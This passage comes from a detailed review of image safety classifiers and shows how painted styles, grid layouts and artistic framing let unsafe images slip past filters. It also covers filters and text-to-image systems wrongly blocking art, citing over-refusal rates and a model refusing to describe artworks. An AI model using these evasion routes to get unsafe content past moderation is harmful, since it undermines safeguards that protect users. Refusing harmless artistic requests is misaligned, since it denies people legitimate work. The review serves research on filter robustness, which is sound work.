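The painting passes the filter because its content, though unchanged, makes up a smaller part of the whole vector. In general, adding a style vector r times as long as the content vector divides the similarity by √(1 + r²). In this example, the painting passes whenever r is above about 0.48.

The toy case shows that the mechanism is possible, but not that it happens in any real filter. The photograph in that case scores only just above the threshold. A photograph with a similarity of 0.35 would drop to 0.313 as a painting, and the filter would still block it. If this mechanism is the cause, a filter should mainly miss paintings whose photographic counterparts it barely catches.

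The result also depends on the right angles, which are assumed for convenience. Many museum paintings are nudes, so the direction for "oil painting" in CLIP might lean slightly towards "nude". If the cosine between the style vector and the concept were 0.1, the similarity would become (0.30 + 0.05)/1.118 ≈ 0.313, which is higher than for the photograph, and the filter would be stricter with paintings. If the style leaned away from the concept by the same amount, the similarity would fall to 0.224. Real embeddings may not even separate neatly into content plus style.

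There is some evidence that CLIP embeddings encode more than content. When Qu and colleagues plotted their images' CLIP embeddings in two dimensions, generated images and images from the web fell into different regions. The researchers had collected both groups with the same 158 search terms, so the subjects were at least roughly alike. But the groups differed in more than style, and the plot doesn't show the length or direction of the style component.

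This kind of dilution can get an image past Stable Diffusion's filter because the filter uses fixed thresholds. It would not change the output of Q16, which is also built on CLIP but picks whichever of its "positive" and "negative" embeddings is closer to the image. Suppose a photograph scores 0.30 against the negative embedding and 0.28 against the positive one. Adding the same style vector, at right angles to both, lowers these scores to 0.268 and 0.250. The negative score is still higher, so Q16 still flags the picture. If Q16 misses a painting of something it caught in a photograph, either the style vector is closer to the positive embedding than to the negative one, or CLIP's embedding of the painting doesn't capture some of the content.

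It is a pity, then, that the oil-painting experiment left out Stable Diffusion's filter, which is the one where dilution is most plausible.

### An exemption learned from labels

A classifier can also recognise unsafe content in a painting but permit it because it learned to do so from its training examples. This learned exemption exists only as a statistical pattern that the developer may not know about, whereas Meta's exemption for real-world art is a written rule that people can read and amend.

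A painted style may get some unsafe pictures past a filter but not others. In an invented example, the body shown in a picture would on its own make the odds 9 to 1 that the picture is unsafe, a score of 0.9. Visible brushwork is 20 times as common among the safe training images as among the unsafe ones. A classifier that treats the two as independent evidence divides the odds by 20, which leaves 9 to 20, or a score of about 0.31. If the filter's threshold is 0.5, the picture passes. A more explicit picture, with odds of 99 to 1 from the body alone, would end at about 5 to 1, or 0.83, and the filter would still block it.

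In LAION's training set, drawings as a whole do not seem to have counted as safe more often than other images. About 42% of the images in its two drawn classes, "drawing" and "hentai", counted as unsafe, against about 40% in its other three classes, so knowing that a picture is drawn should barely change the score. However, the added WikiArt paintings all counted as safe, while the unsafe drawings were mostly anime. If LAION's detector learned an exemption from this, it should cover pictures that resemble museum paintings but not those that resemble anime. Testing both kinds of picture would be easy and would help distinguish such an exemption from a general weakness with anything drawn, which would show up in both.

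Training labels can also lead a classifier to flag harmless drawings. The *NSFW Data Scraper* collection has one class for harmless drawings and another for pornographic ones. NsfwSpy, a package for moderating users' uploads, has no class for harmless drawings. Its documentation, npm's *NsfwSpy.js*, lists 83,000 sexual drawings or animations among some 537,000 training images, and a neutral class of 268,000 images described only as not sexual. Unless the neutral class contains plenty of drawings, a network trained on these images could learn to treat being drawn as a sign of sexual content. Blocking harmless cartoons would then be a greater concern for its developers than missing explicit ones.

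A filter could come to exempt paintings even without training on safety labels. CLIP learned from captions, and the caption of a painted nude may well contain the painter's name and the title, while the caption of a similar photograph would include the word "nude". CLIP would then place the painting nearer to "Renaissance" and further from the words on a filter's list. This is a guess about the captions, but it is almost the only way Stable Diffusion's filter could have acquired an exemption, since it has no known labelled training.

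This explanation overlaps with texture bias. In the conflict test, the network's prediction for the cat with elephant skin shifted towards "elephant" because the network had learned to associate that skin with elephants. A nudity classifier whose safe training examples include paintings can likewise learn to treat canvas and brushwork as evidence for "safe". Its reliance on texture then strengthens the exemption for paintings.

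### Telling the explanations apart

The design of each classifier narrows the possibilities before anyone runs a test.

| Classifier | Art among its labelled images | Could dilution alone cause a miss? | Could labels have taught an exemption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's filter | No labelled training known | Yes, because its limits are fixed | No, though captions might have |
| Q16 | None, only photographs | No, because it picks the nearer of two embeddings | No |
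| LAION's detector | Safe and unsafe drawings; WikiArt only as safe | Possibly | Yes, for museum-like paintings |
| NudeNet's classifier | Probably, including hentai | It does not use CLIP | Possibly, depending on unpublished counts |

Q16 is the most useful case here because it rules out two explanations. If it catches a photograph but misses the matching painting, the cause can't be its labels, which contained no art, or dilution alone. That leaves a distribution shift, either in the decision rule or in CLIP itself, or a bias that CLIP picked up from captions.

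For the other classifiers, a tester needs controls, such as pictures of harmless objects. If a network recognises a painted bicycle as reliably as a photographed one but misses nudity in paintings that it detects in photographs, it does not have a general inability to recognise things in paintings. This check is simple with CLIP, which can compare a picture with any words the tester chooses, but harder with NudeNet's classifier, which has only two outputs and cannot report a bicycle.

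With CLIP, the tester can also compare how the similarity to each concept changes. Pure dilution lowers the similarity to every concept in the picture by the same ratio, so the similarities to "bicycle," "street" and the forbidden concept all fall but keep their order. If the order changes, something other than pure dilution is involved. A drop in similarity to the forbidden concept alone would look more like an exemption.

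Another approach keeps the encoder unchanged and trains a new decision rule on its embeddings, using training data that includes stylised unsafe images labelled as unsafe. If the new rule detects the unsafe paintings, the information was in the embedding and the old rule failed to use it. Qu and colleagues did something similar when they trained small networks on CLIP embeddings of their own images. The networks reached an F1 of 0.859 on held-out images from the same collection. This is encouraging for CLIP as an encoder, but they did not report results for paintings separately, so the networks might have done well on photographs and badly on art.

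A classifier's confidence is a poor guide to whether it missed a painting because the style was unfamiliar or because it had learned to exempt paintings. Networks can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar pictures, and the learned exemption in the toy case produced a fairly hesitant score of 0.31. Qu and colleagues found that four conventional classifiers tended to be less confident on generated images than on web images, which fits distribution shift. However, the comparison seems to rest on images that the classifiers judged correctly, so it is weak evidence about the misses.

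The cleanest test of an exemption would be to train the same network twice on the same pictures, changing only whether explicit paintings are labeled safe or unsafe, and compare the misses on new paintings. Unfamiliar texture would affect both versions equally, because both would have trained on the same paintings. Only a filter's developer can run this test with its real training data. For most widely used filters, that data is private, undocumented or, in NudeNet's case, material that nobody should download.

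## What benchmark tests show about stylised unsafe images

Outsiders can't retrain most filters, so nearly all the evidence about stylised images comes from benchmarks, which run existing classifiers on a fixed set of labelled pictures. The main one is *UnsafeBench*, which Qu and colleagues released as a preprint in 2024 and published at a computer security conference in 2025. They compared scores on pictures from the web and from image generators, examined the classifiers' errors, and ran an experiment in which they turned unsafe photographs into paintings. The experiment is the most relevant to the style gap, but it used only 17 photographs.

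### The pictures and their labels

The benchmark covers the 11 categories in OpenAI's 2022 content policy for DALL·E: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content, illegal activity, deception, politics, health and spam. Qu and colleagues split the policy's definitions into search terms and had a language model suggest ten more examples for each category. After checking the terms by hand, they had 158. They used these to search LAION-5B, which contains pictures from the web, and Lexica, a public gallery of over five million AI-generated images. The searches returned 12,932 different pictures. They discarded 2,786, mainly as noise, leaving 10,146 pictures, including 4,048 unsafe ones.

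The safe pictures came from the same searches as the unsafe ones, so many are borderline. A non-sexual picture that turns up in a search for sexual content is harder to classify than a picture of a cat. Qu and colleagues made the test difficult on purpose, but this means filters probably score worse on the benchmark than they would on everyday requests.

Qu and colleagues reported higher agreement between labellers in their final paper than in the preprint. The preprint gives a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, which counts as moderate. The final paper gives 0.697, which counts as substantial, and a raw agreement of 78%. Both versions report the same numbers of safe, unsafe and discarded pictures, so the researchers apparently recalculated kappa without relabelling anything. The two new figures are also hard to reconcile, because if there are three possible labels, two people who agree on 78% of pictures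 can't have a kappa above 0.67. The figures would roughly fit if the researchers had counted each unsafe category as a separate label, but that is a guess. *Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work suggesting that some of the labels are wrong, and does not rely on them in its own tests.

### Scores on web pictures and generated pictures

Seven of the eight classifiers cover sexual content, more than cover any other category. Their F1 scores on that category were:

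| Classifier | Web pictures | Generated pictures | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's filter | 0.833 | 0.727 | −0.106 |
| LAION's detector | 0.783 | 0.678 | −0.105 |
| NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 | −0.054 |
| GPT-4V | 0.866 | 0.827 | −0.039 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.796 | 0.757 | −0.039 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.692 | 0.815 | +0.123 |
| LLaVA | 0.674 | 0.866 | +0.192 |

LLaVA improved even more than MultiHeaded, which learned from generated images, so generated pictures are not simply harder.

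F1 also depends on the share of pictures that are unsafe, which differs between the two sources. By the preprint's count, 352 of the 510 web pictures in this category are unsafe (69%), compared with 331 of the 544 generated ones (61%). A filter that blocked everything would score 0.82 on the web pictures and 0.76 on the generated ones. The second score is higher than those of Stable Diffusion's filter, LAION's detector and NudeNet on the generated pictures. For any filter that does better than chance, the difference in the unsafe share can lower F1 by at most 0.06, so it could explain much of the three smaller drops in the table, but not the drops of more than 0.10.

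In other categories, the mix of safe and unsafe pictures matters far more. About 22% of the web pictures in the hate category are unsafe, compared with 10% of the generated ones, and all five classifiers that cover hate scored lower on generated pictures. For political content, the unsafe share is 41% for web pictures and 76% for generated ones, and all five classifiers that cover politics scored higher on generated pictures. Averaging over all categories mostly hides these differences. GPT-4V averaged 0.71 on both sources, while Q16's average rose from 0.58 on web pictures to 0.62 on generated ones, even though its labelled training images were all photographs.

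Violence is a more useful comparison because the proportion of unsafe pictures wouldn't explain a drop in F1. Unsafe pictures make up 39% of the web group and 45% of the generated group, which should raise F1 slightly on generated pictures. Yet F1 fell from 0.693 to 0.612 for Q16 and from 0.774 to 0.712 for GPT-4V, so something about the generated pictures made these two classifiers less accurate. The other three classifiers that cover violence improved.

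The style gap concerns only missed unsafe pictures, but a filter's F1 score can also drop because it wrongly blocks more safe ones. Stable Diffusion's filter would get both of its scores in the table if it had the same recall on both sources, catching 75% of the unsafe pictures, but wrongly blocked 11% of the safe web pictures and 49% of the safe generated ones.

The researchers' breakdown of errors on sexual content makes that reading unlikely for Stable Diffusion's filter, LAION's detector and NudeNet taken together. The numbers imply that the breakdown covers every picture that at least one of the three got wrong:

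| | Web pictures | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, missed by at least one filter | 184 of 352 (52%) | 220 of 331 (66%) |
| Safe, blocked by at least one filter | 128 of 158 (81%) | 121 of 213 (57%) |

As a group, the three filters flagged generated pictures less readily, with more misses and fewer false positives. This would be consistent with style making unsafe content harder to detect, but several other differences between the two sources could also explain it.

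### Generated does not mean stylised

Qu and colleagues labelled each picture by source but not by style, so their scores can't be split into photographs and art. Lexica's pictures, most of which came from Stable Diffusion, include photorealistic scenes as well as paintings. The web pictures, from LAION-5B, probably include a fair number of drawings, because the search terms for sexual content included "cartoon or animated nudity" and those for other categories included political cartoons and disturbing illustrations.

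Comparing sources could therefore make the style gap look much smaller than it is. Suppose a filter catches 90% of unsafe photographs and 60% of unsafe paintings, a style gap of 30 percentage points. If paintings make up 10% of the unsafe web pictures and 40% of the unsafe generated ones, and the rest are photographs, the filter catches 87% of the web pictures and 78% of the generated ones, a difference of only 9 points.

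It could also suggest a gap where none exists. A filter that ignored style could produce the same 9 points if it made more errors on generated pictures because they are noisier. To separate these cases, someone would have to label the style of every picture, or at least of a large sample.

### What the missed pictures looked like

To sort the errors, Qu and colleagues converted each misclassified picture into a CLIP embedding, grouped pictures with similar embeddings into four clusters for each source, and examined the picture nearest the centre of each cluster.

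Of the four clusters of generated sexual pictures that filters missed, two centred on artistic nudes and two on grids of smaller pictures. The grid clusters contained 121 pictures in total, and the nude clusters contained 99. For violence, the researchers examined the errors of Q16 and GPT-4V. Three of the four clusters of missed generated pictures centred on artistic scenes such as fights, and one of those three also centred on a grid.

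The researchers hypothesised from this that artistic rendering and grid layouts make classifiers less effective. In the preprint, they wrote that these features contribute to the drop, but in the final paper they softened this to "potentially contribute".

The clusters reasonably suggest a hypothesis, but they are poor evidence for it because they contain only errors. About 45% of the missed generated pictures were in clusters centred on artistic nudes. If 45% of the pictures that the filters caught were also artistic, style would have made no difference. Painted nudes may well be popular with users of a gallery like Lexica, and therefore common among both the hits and the misses. The researchers did not report how common art was among the hits.

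The centre of a cluster is also only one picture, and the others may resemble it more in subject or layout than in style. Because CLIP embeddings encode style, grouping images by them would tend to produce some clusters of art from any collection with enough art, whether or not art was hard to classify.

Qu and colleagues add that filters rarely missed realistic nudity from the web. That is hard to reconcile with 184 misses among the web pictures, unless most of the missed pictures were drawings or showed something milder.

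Hate symbols would be better evidence than nudes. The researchers found 58 pictures with hateful content that both Q16 and GPT-4V classified as safe, including tattooed swastikas and an antisemitic caricature that circulates as a meme. However, a photograph of a tattoo isn't a stylised image, and the researchers did not sort the 58 by style. The count is also puzzling because GPT-4V missed 14.4% of the 160 unsafe pictures in the hate category, or about 23, so most of the 58 must have come from other categories.

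### Turning photographs into paintings

Qu and colleagues then tested their hypothesis by changing the style of pictures while trying to keep their content the same. They took 40 realistic unsafe pictures from LAION-5B, 20 sexual and 20 violent. LAION's detector and NudeNet had already identified the sexual pictures correctly, and Q16 had correctly identified the violent ones. The researchers used Stable Diffusion to make six oil-painting versions of each picture at increasing strengths. They also made three grid versions of each, giving 240 painted versions and 120 grids.

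An image generator can change what a picture shows as well as how it looks, so the researchers checked the versions by hand for altered content. This left 17 of the 40 originals, with 153 versions (102 paintings and 51 grids). That is exactly nine versions per original, so the researchers seem to have dropped an original whenever any of its versions failed.

They then ran the three classifiers on what was left. Detection generally fell as the painting effect grew stronger, and it also fell as the grids became finer. They plotted the results as curves without printing the percentages, so the direction of these effects is clearer than their size. The final paper presents this as confirming that artistic rendering and grid layouts affect such classifiers.

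The design is much better than comparing web pictures with generated ones, because each painting is paired with a photograph of the same scene. But "confirms" is too strong, mainly because of how the researchers chose the originals.

The relevant classifier had already caught every original, so detection started at 100% and could only fall. Some fall is likely even if style has no effect, because the classifier will have caught some of the originals by chance. For example, a filter might always catch 60 of 100 unsafe scenes and catch the other 40 half of the time, depending on the lighting and the angle. It would catch about 80 in a first set of photographs. If a tester photographed only those 80 scenes again, the filter would catch about 70, or 88%, a drop of 12 percentage points without any change in style.

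A steady decline as strength increases is less likely to be luck than a single drop. But a stronger setting also changes the picture more, so an image that was originally detected by luck is more likely to be missed. The test lacks a control in which the same generator remakes each picture at the same six strengths but keeps it looking like a photograph. If detection fell just as much in that control, the cause would be the generator's changes, not the style. Style would be the obvious explanation if detection fell only for the paintings.

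The grids are the closest thing the experiment has to a control, and they are some evidence against an explanation specific to art. Rearranging a photograph into a grid leaves its photographic texture largely intact, yet detection still fell, so these classifiers evidently lose accuracy under at least one change unrelated to painting. One can't meaningfully compare a strength of 0.4 with a three-by-three grid, so the experiment doesn't establish which of the two changes harms detection more.

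Loss of content is another possible cause. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025), which describes a dataset for studying distribution shift, warns that stylising a picture can distort it until people no longer recognise the main object. Its developers chose styles with an automated filter, then checked them by dividing a network's accuracy on stylised pictures by its accuracy on the originals. All the chosen styles scored above 0.8, but a style just above that figure would still reduce the network's accuracy on ordinary subjects by almost a fifth. The manual check in *UnsafeBench* should have removed the worst cases, but a person can agree that a painting still shows a nude or a wound even when the detail that made the photograph explicit has blurred.

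The check also changed the sample by removing 23 of the 40 originals. The remaining 17 are scenes whose content survives repainting, perhaps because they have one large figure and little fine detail. Style may matter most in crowded scenes, but generators may also spoil the content of those scenes most often. The results for the 17 remaining scenes provide little evidence about either possibility.

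Seventeen paintings are also too few for a precise estimate. Suppose, hypothetically, that a classifier caught 12 of the 17 at some strength, or 71%. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 47% to 87%, so the filter might miss half of the unsafe paintings or only one in eight. The real uncertainty may be larger. Q16 does not cover sexual content, and the researchers chose the violent pictures using Q16 alone, so each classifier probably had a fair test on only some of the 17. If a classifier caught 6 of 8, the interval would be about 41% to 93%. Testing each photograph at six strengths doesn't solve this, because the six versions are not independent.

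The experiment also used only one style and one generator. Oil paintings keep much of the shading and colour of a photograph, so a classifier that works on them might fail on line drawings, or the reverse. All three classifiers date from 2022 or earlier, and the experiment did not include GPT-4V or the other vision-language judges.

The experiment is still evidence, though weak, of a style gap. Three classifiers of different designs all did worse on paintings of scenes they had caught in photographs, and the researchers had at least tried to hold the content fixed. A developer who relied on one of these classifiers would be unwise to ignore the result. But the experiment can't establish how large the gap is or that the painted style caused all of it.

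### Later tests

A larger test of the same kind, with several artistic styles and fixed content, would settle much of this, but nobody seems to have published one. The closest is by Alecci and colleagues, who found that simple changes to a picture's appearance could change the verdicts of three commercial moderation services from unsafe to safe. However, they included no artistic styles and, like Qu and colleagues, retested only pictures that the service had already flagged. *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (Mustafa, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a study of ways to defeat filters, also lists artistic framing among the techniques that get past them.

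## When filters wrongly block art

Image safety classifiers also block harmless art. Riccio and colleagues measured how often this happens with nudity, counting every artistic nude as safe. Policies differ on whether to allow artistic nudity. A museum policy in *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a moderation benchmark, permits nudity in classical art, while a rule in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) forbids artistic nudity even without sexual intent.

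### Three classifiers on three collections

Riccio and colleagues ran three classifiers, NudeNet, OpenNSFW2 and Private Detector, on the same three collections: 143 censored artworks, 3,173 nudes from WikiArt and 3,043 pornographic pictures from Reddit. The censored works came from Don't Delete Art, a group that campaigns against the removal of art from social media. Almost 80 contemporary artists had given the group works that platforms, most often Instagram, removed between 2016 and 2023. Nearly half of the WikiArt nudes dated from 1900 to 1950. The researchers chose recent Reddit posts that were unlikely to be in the classifiers' training data.

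The classifiers flagged these shares of each collection as unsafe:

| Classifier | Censored art | WikiArt nudes | Pornography |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 34.7% | 8.0% | 95.8% |
| OpenNSFW2 | 47.9% | 35.8% | 94.7% |
| Private Detector | 21.5% | 7.4% | 72.2% |

Private Detector flagged the least art, but it also missed more than a quarter of the pornography, so it was not better at telling the two apart. NudeNet flagged almost as few WikiArt nudes and caught far more pornography. OpenNSFW2 did worse than NudeNet on all three collections.

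The rates for the censored works are a poor guide to contemporary nudes in general. Platforms had already removed all of these works, so if they use similar classifiers, the collection will contain an unusual number of pictures that such classifiers flag. But the three classifiers passed most of the works, so the platforms probably use stricter models or apply their own policies. Outsiders can't check this, which is why the researchers used open classifiers as stand-ins. The WikiArt rates may be too low, because some of the paintings are famous and may have been in the training data.

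The three classifiers also disagreed on 83 of the 143 censored works. All three flagged 5 and all three passed 55. If their decisions had been unrelated, all three would still have flagged about 5, so those 5 may be a coincidence. On WikiArt, the same calculation gives about 7 unanimous flags, but there were 81, so some of those paintings must share something that all three classifiers respond to.

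### Which paintings they flagged

The 81 paintings are by 50 artists, among whom Zinaida Serebriakova, a Russian-born painter of soft, lifelike nudes, stands out. All three classifiers flagged 11 of the 53 works by Serebriakova, but only 3 of the 54 by Amedeo Modigliani, who elongated bodies and simplified faces. The two were born in the same year and both worked in Paris, so period is unlikely to explain the difference. Riccio and colleagues take it as evidence that classifiers are more likely to censor some artistic styles than others.

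Chance is not a plausible explanation for Serebriakova's result. Across the whole collection, 2.6% of works were flagged by all three classifiers, and at that rate she would have had one or two flagged works. But Modigliani's 5.6% is also above the average, which counts against the idea that his distortions protected him. The researchers also compared individual artists, not movements or media, and two painters can differ in more than style. Among the censored works, those that all three classifiers flagged were no more explicit than those that all three passed, but they tended to show the body in the centre of the picture, with fewer objects around it. Serebriakova's compositions may therefore matter as much as her way of painting skin.

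Older paintings also did worse. For pictures of women, the false positive rates were:

| Period | NudeNet | OpenNSFW2 | Private Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1800 | 10.3% | 50.8% | 9.7% |
| 1800–1850 | 13.4% | 45.5% | 6.2% |
| 1850–1900 | 11.8% | 38.9% | 9.7% |
| 1900–1950 | 7.8% | 36.9% | 8.1% |
| 1950–2000 | 4.9% | 29.8% | 5.6% |
| 2000–2023 | 7.9% | 20.6% | 5.6% |

The trend is clear for OpenNSFW2 but much weaker for the other two, especially Private Detector. It disappears among the 81 paintings that all three flagged, which are spread over the periods in roughly the same proportions as the whole collection.

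Two of the classifiers flagged female nudes more often than male ones. NudeNet flagged 8.3% of the female nudes and 5.5% of the male ones, and Private Detector flagged 7.7% and 4.5%. OpenNSFW2 flagged about 35% of both.

### Does realism explain the pattern?

The classifiers may have learned what pornography looks like mainly from photographs, which would explain most of these results. They would then flag a nude more often the more it resembles a photograph. Lifelike bodies are more typical of painting before 1900 than after, and more typical of Serebriakova than of Modigliani. The censored works also fit this explanation, since 67% of them were photographs or photorealistic drawings and all three classifiers flagged them more often than the WikiArt nudes.

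Realism could explain the entire difference between the two art collections. Suppose each classifier flagged the less realistic third of the censored works at the same rate as WikiArt. To match its overall rate on the censored works, NudeNet would then have to flag about 48% of the photographs and photorealistic drawings, OpenNSFW2 about 54%, and Private Detector about 28%. These figures are plausible because each lies between the classifier's rate on WikiArt and its rate on pornography. The difference could also arise because the censored collection consists of works that platforms had already removed.

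The printed examples don't show whether realism explains the gap between the collections either. All three classifiers flagged a polished academic nude by John William Godward, which fits that explanation, but they also flagged a nude by Lucian Freud that is hard to mistake for a photograph. They all passed a work by Andrew Wyeth, a realist. Riccio and colleagues say the reasons for the gap remain unclear. Nobody rated how lifelike the pictures were, so realism is still only a good guess that fits most of the data.

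### Retraining on museum nudes

The researchers then tried to teach the classifiers about art by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on new examples. They set aside all 143 censored works and 145 pictures from each of the other collections for testing. They used the remaining WikiArt nudes as safe examples and the remaining Reddit pictures as unsafe ones. For NudeNet and OpenNSFW2, they retrained only the last layer, which turns the features the network has extracted into a classification. For Private Detector, they continued the training.

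After this training, all three classifiers judged more than 95% of the WikiArt and Reddit test pictures correctly, but each still flagged about 40% of the censored works. The share of censored works that NudeNet passed fell from 65.3% to 64.3%, OpenNSFW2's rose from 52.1% to 57.9%, and Private Detector's fell from 78.5% to 57.9%.

The choice of training pictures probably explains much of this. The safe examples were mostly paintings and the unsafe ones were recent photographs from Reddit, so a network could separate them almost perfectly by whether they looked painted, without learning anything about pornography. Most of the censored works are photographs or look like them, so a network that relied on this shortcut would classify them as pornography.

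Private Detector's results fit this account best. After training, it caught much more pornography but also passed more of the WikiArt nudes, so a general increase in strictness doesn't explain its worse results on the censored works. It became stricter with those works, as it did with the photographs.

Riccio and colleagues conclude instead that visual information may not be enough to tell the censored works from pornography. Their experiment only weakly supports this, because the training data included no censored works and the researchers left the features unchanged for two of the classifiers. A network trained on artistic photographs as well as paintings might have done better.

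### Comparing pictures with phrases

Their next method did do better, and it needed no training on labelled nudes. The researchers wrote five phrases for art, such as "Fine Art Nudity" and "Human Form in Art", and five for pornography, such as "Obscene Nudity" and "Adult Material". An open version of CLIP turned the phrases and each picture into embeddings. Every phrase then voted for its own group, with more weight the closer it lay to the picture. In effect, a picture x counted as art if

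sim(x, a₁) + … + sim(x, a₅) > sim(x, p₁) + … + sim(x, p₅),

where a₁ to a₅ are the art phrases and p₁ to p₅ the pornographic ones. Stable Diffusion's filter also compares pictures with phrases, but it has fixed limits and no phrases that count in a picture's favour.

With all ten phrases, the method correctly classified 84.7% of the censored works, 97.9% of the WikiArt nudes and 82.8% of the pornography, beating Private Detector on all three collections. Compared with NudeNet, it wrongly flagged fewer of the censored works (15.3% versus 34.7%) but missed more of the pornography (17.2% versus 4.2%). A site that mainly wants to block pornography might well keep NudeNet.

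Riccio and colleagues present this as a gain from combining images with text. CLIP was trained on both, but the method used the same ten phrases for every picture and had no access to a picture's title, artist or caption. The pixels alone therefore contain enough information to recognise most of the censored works as art, at least by the researchers' labels, and the retrained classifiers had failed to use it.

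The pornography that the method missed is more informative than the scores. None of it showed intercourse, and most of it showed women in refined poses and careful lighting. The method may have missed these pictures partly because they were milder. But pose and lighting also make a photograph look like art, so a method that passes images for resembling "Fine Art Nudity" will pass pornography that has them. The researchers labelled all the pictures by the forum they came from, so some of these might count as art under a different labelling rule.

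### False alarms without any art

Some false alarms that look like bias against art also occur with ordinary photographs. In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) tested Stable Diffusion's filter, LAION's detector and an older convolutional network on two collections of pictures of people. One had 11,106 pictures from the web, and the other had 11,628 everyday scenes. They treated every picture as safe, so they counted every flag as a false positive.

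LAION's detector flagged 18.5% of the web pictures of women and 0.7% of those of men. For the everyday scenes, the rates were 5.1% and 0.8%. The convolutional network also flagged women more often, though it rarely flagged anyone. Stable Diffusion's filter showed only a small difference on the web pictures (5.5% and 4.1%) and none on the everyday scenes. Some of the web pictures had a sexual tone, which may explain part of the 18.5%, but Leu and colleagues report that most of the flagged women were doing ordinary things such as eating, playing sports or posing for a camera.

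To find out why, they hid parts of each picture and recorded how the score changed. For LAION's detector, the most influential region was usually a face, especially a woman's. In one picture, it was the face of a woman standing next to a man who was wearing much less than she was. Stable Diffusion's filter responded to sausages, bananas and the holes in doughnuts, presumably because they resemble something on its hidden list of concepts.

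Leu and colleagues argue that such classifiers will censor art that shows women. The inference is reasonable, and the WikiArt study's higher rates for female nudes are consistent with it, but Leu and colleagues tested no art and did not measure misses. Their results also suggest another way to read the comparison of painters. If a recognisable female face raises the score in paintings too, Modigliani's mask-like faces may have lowered his paintings' scores more than his elongated bodies did. This is speculative because the two studies used different classifiers.

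### Blocked works and refused requests since 2025

Newer evidence is mostly indirect. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often text-to-image systems refuse harmless prompts that sound harmful. For prompts on sexual topics, Imagen 3 refused 68% and FLUX1.1 Pro 62%. DALL·E 3 refused 34% through its API and 36.5% in ChatGPT, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 refused 7.5%. These rates are probably higher than an ordinary user would have seen, because the researchers kept only prompts that another model tended to refuse. They also did not count artistic requests separately, and all these systems are now old.

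Stable Diffusion's low rate again reflects leniency rather than better judgement. Its filter blocked only 16.5% of the results from harmful sexual prompts, while the other systems refused at least 98.5%. DALL·E 3 struck a better balance than Imagen 3 or FLUX1.1 Pro. It refused nearly as many harmful prompts as they did, but only a little over half as many harmless ones. It still refused about a third of the harmless prompts.

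Models that describe or judge images can also refuse or flag art. In *Speaking images. A novel framework for the automated self-description of artworks* (2025), researchers asked a model to describe artworks, and it sometimes refused. They blame Llama Guard 3 Vision, a safety model from Meta, for ignoring the artistic and historical purpose of the request. But the describing model may have refused on its own, since Llama Guard normally returns a verdict rather than a written refusal. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) includes a response in which a vision-language judge correctly describes a white statue of a nude woman and then marks it as a violation. This is a single example, and the judge may have been following its policy.

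Nearly all of this concerns nudity. For blood, Bao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VMODA*, reviewed 43 pictures that a public dataset labelled as bloody but their own system had classified as normal. They judged 30 of them to be normal, and many of these showed red pigment or horror-themed imagery. These were errors in the dataset's labels, but a classifier trained on such labels could learn to treat red paint as blood.

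Wrongly removing art can harm artists, but disputes over removed posts rarely reveal what caused the removal. LiFO's *Η Erin O’Connor καταγγέλλει δύο μέτρα και δύο σταθμά στο Instagram* reports that Instagram removed two black-and-white photographs that Nick Knight took in 2014 of the model Erin O'Connor, nude and heavily pregnant, then restored them and removed them again. Meta said that its rules allow some artistic content but gave no clear reason for the second removal. *Artist starts legal case against Meta for deleting her Instagram account* (Dawson, 2026) reports that the artist Emma Shapiro, one of the activists behind Don't Delete Art, began a case in July 2026 over the loss of her archive and audience. Neither report establishes that a classifier made the decision.

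### One cause or several

A filter that treats realism as a sign of harm could be both too lenient with art and too harsh on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier scores a picture as 0.6 times its explicitness plus 0.4 times its realism, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and blocks anything above 0.65. An artistic photograph of a nude, with an explicitness of 0.5 and a realism of 1, scores 0.70 and is blocked. A painting of a more explicit scene, with an explicitness of 0.9 and a realism of 0.2, scores 0.62 and passes. Changing the threshold can't fix both errors, because the harmless photograph scores higher than the explicit painting.

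NudeNet fits this explanation best, since there is evidence that it makes both errors. Qu and colleagues found that it generally detected less as they made unsafe photographs look more like oil paintings, and it flagged the mostly photographic censored works over four times as often as the WikiArt nudes. The CLIP method seems to have a related weakness, because it was less likely to flag either art or pornography that looked like art. The convolutional network that Leu and colleagues tested had a related weakness in its design. It sorted pictures into five classes, including pornography and hentai, but blocked a picture only if its pornography score was above 0.7. An explicit drawing correctly recognised as hentai would therefore normally pass. The same design protects harmless drawings from false alarms.

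A filter can block safe pictures and miss unsafe ones simply because its scores for the two overlap, even if realism does not affect those scores. No study has shown that realism is a common cause of both errors. That would require finding that realism raises the scores of both harmless nudes and explicit pictures in the same classifier, with the content held fixed.

A common cause would also not explain many false alarms. A filter's reliance on women's faces has nothing to do with brushwork, and a prompt filter that rejects the word "nude" does so before any image exists. Nobody seems to have measured how often filters wrongly block art on subjects other than nudity, such as paintings of battles or anti-Nazi posters that contain a swastika.

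## Whether newer moderation models handle style better

Many newer moderation models are vision-language judges. They might handle paintings better than the older classifiers, partly because they are usually trained on a much wider range of pictures than nudity filters are, so brushwork should be more familiar to them. Their written policies can also specify whether art is exempt.

Broad training may, however, also teach a judge that art is generally acceptable. Suppose the policy bans hate symbols without mentioning art, and the picture is an oil painting of a street hung with swastika banners. The judge may recognise the banners and still pass the painting because it is art. A tester can check for this by adding "including in paintings and drawings" to the policy. If the judge now blocks the painting, it had probably recognised the banners and applied an exemption that wasn't in the policy.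 If it still passes the painting, it either failed to recognise the banners or failed to apply the policy.

Recent studies have varied the policy or the unsafe detail in a picture more often than the style. They therefore provide a good deal of evidence about how judges err, but much less about whether style causes the errors.

### What a policy says about art

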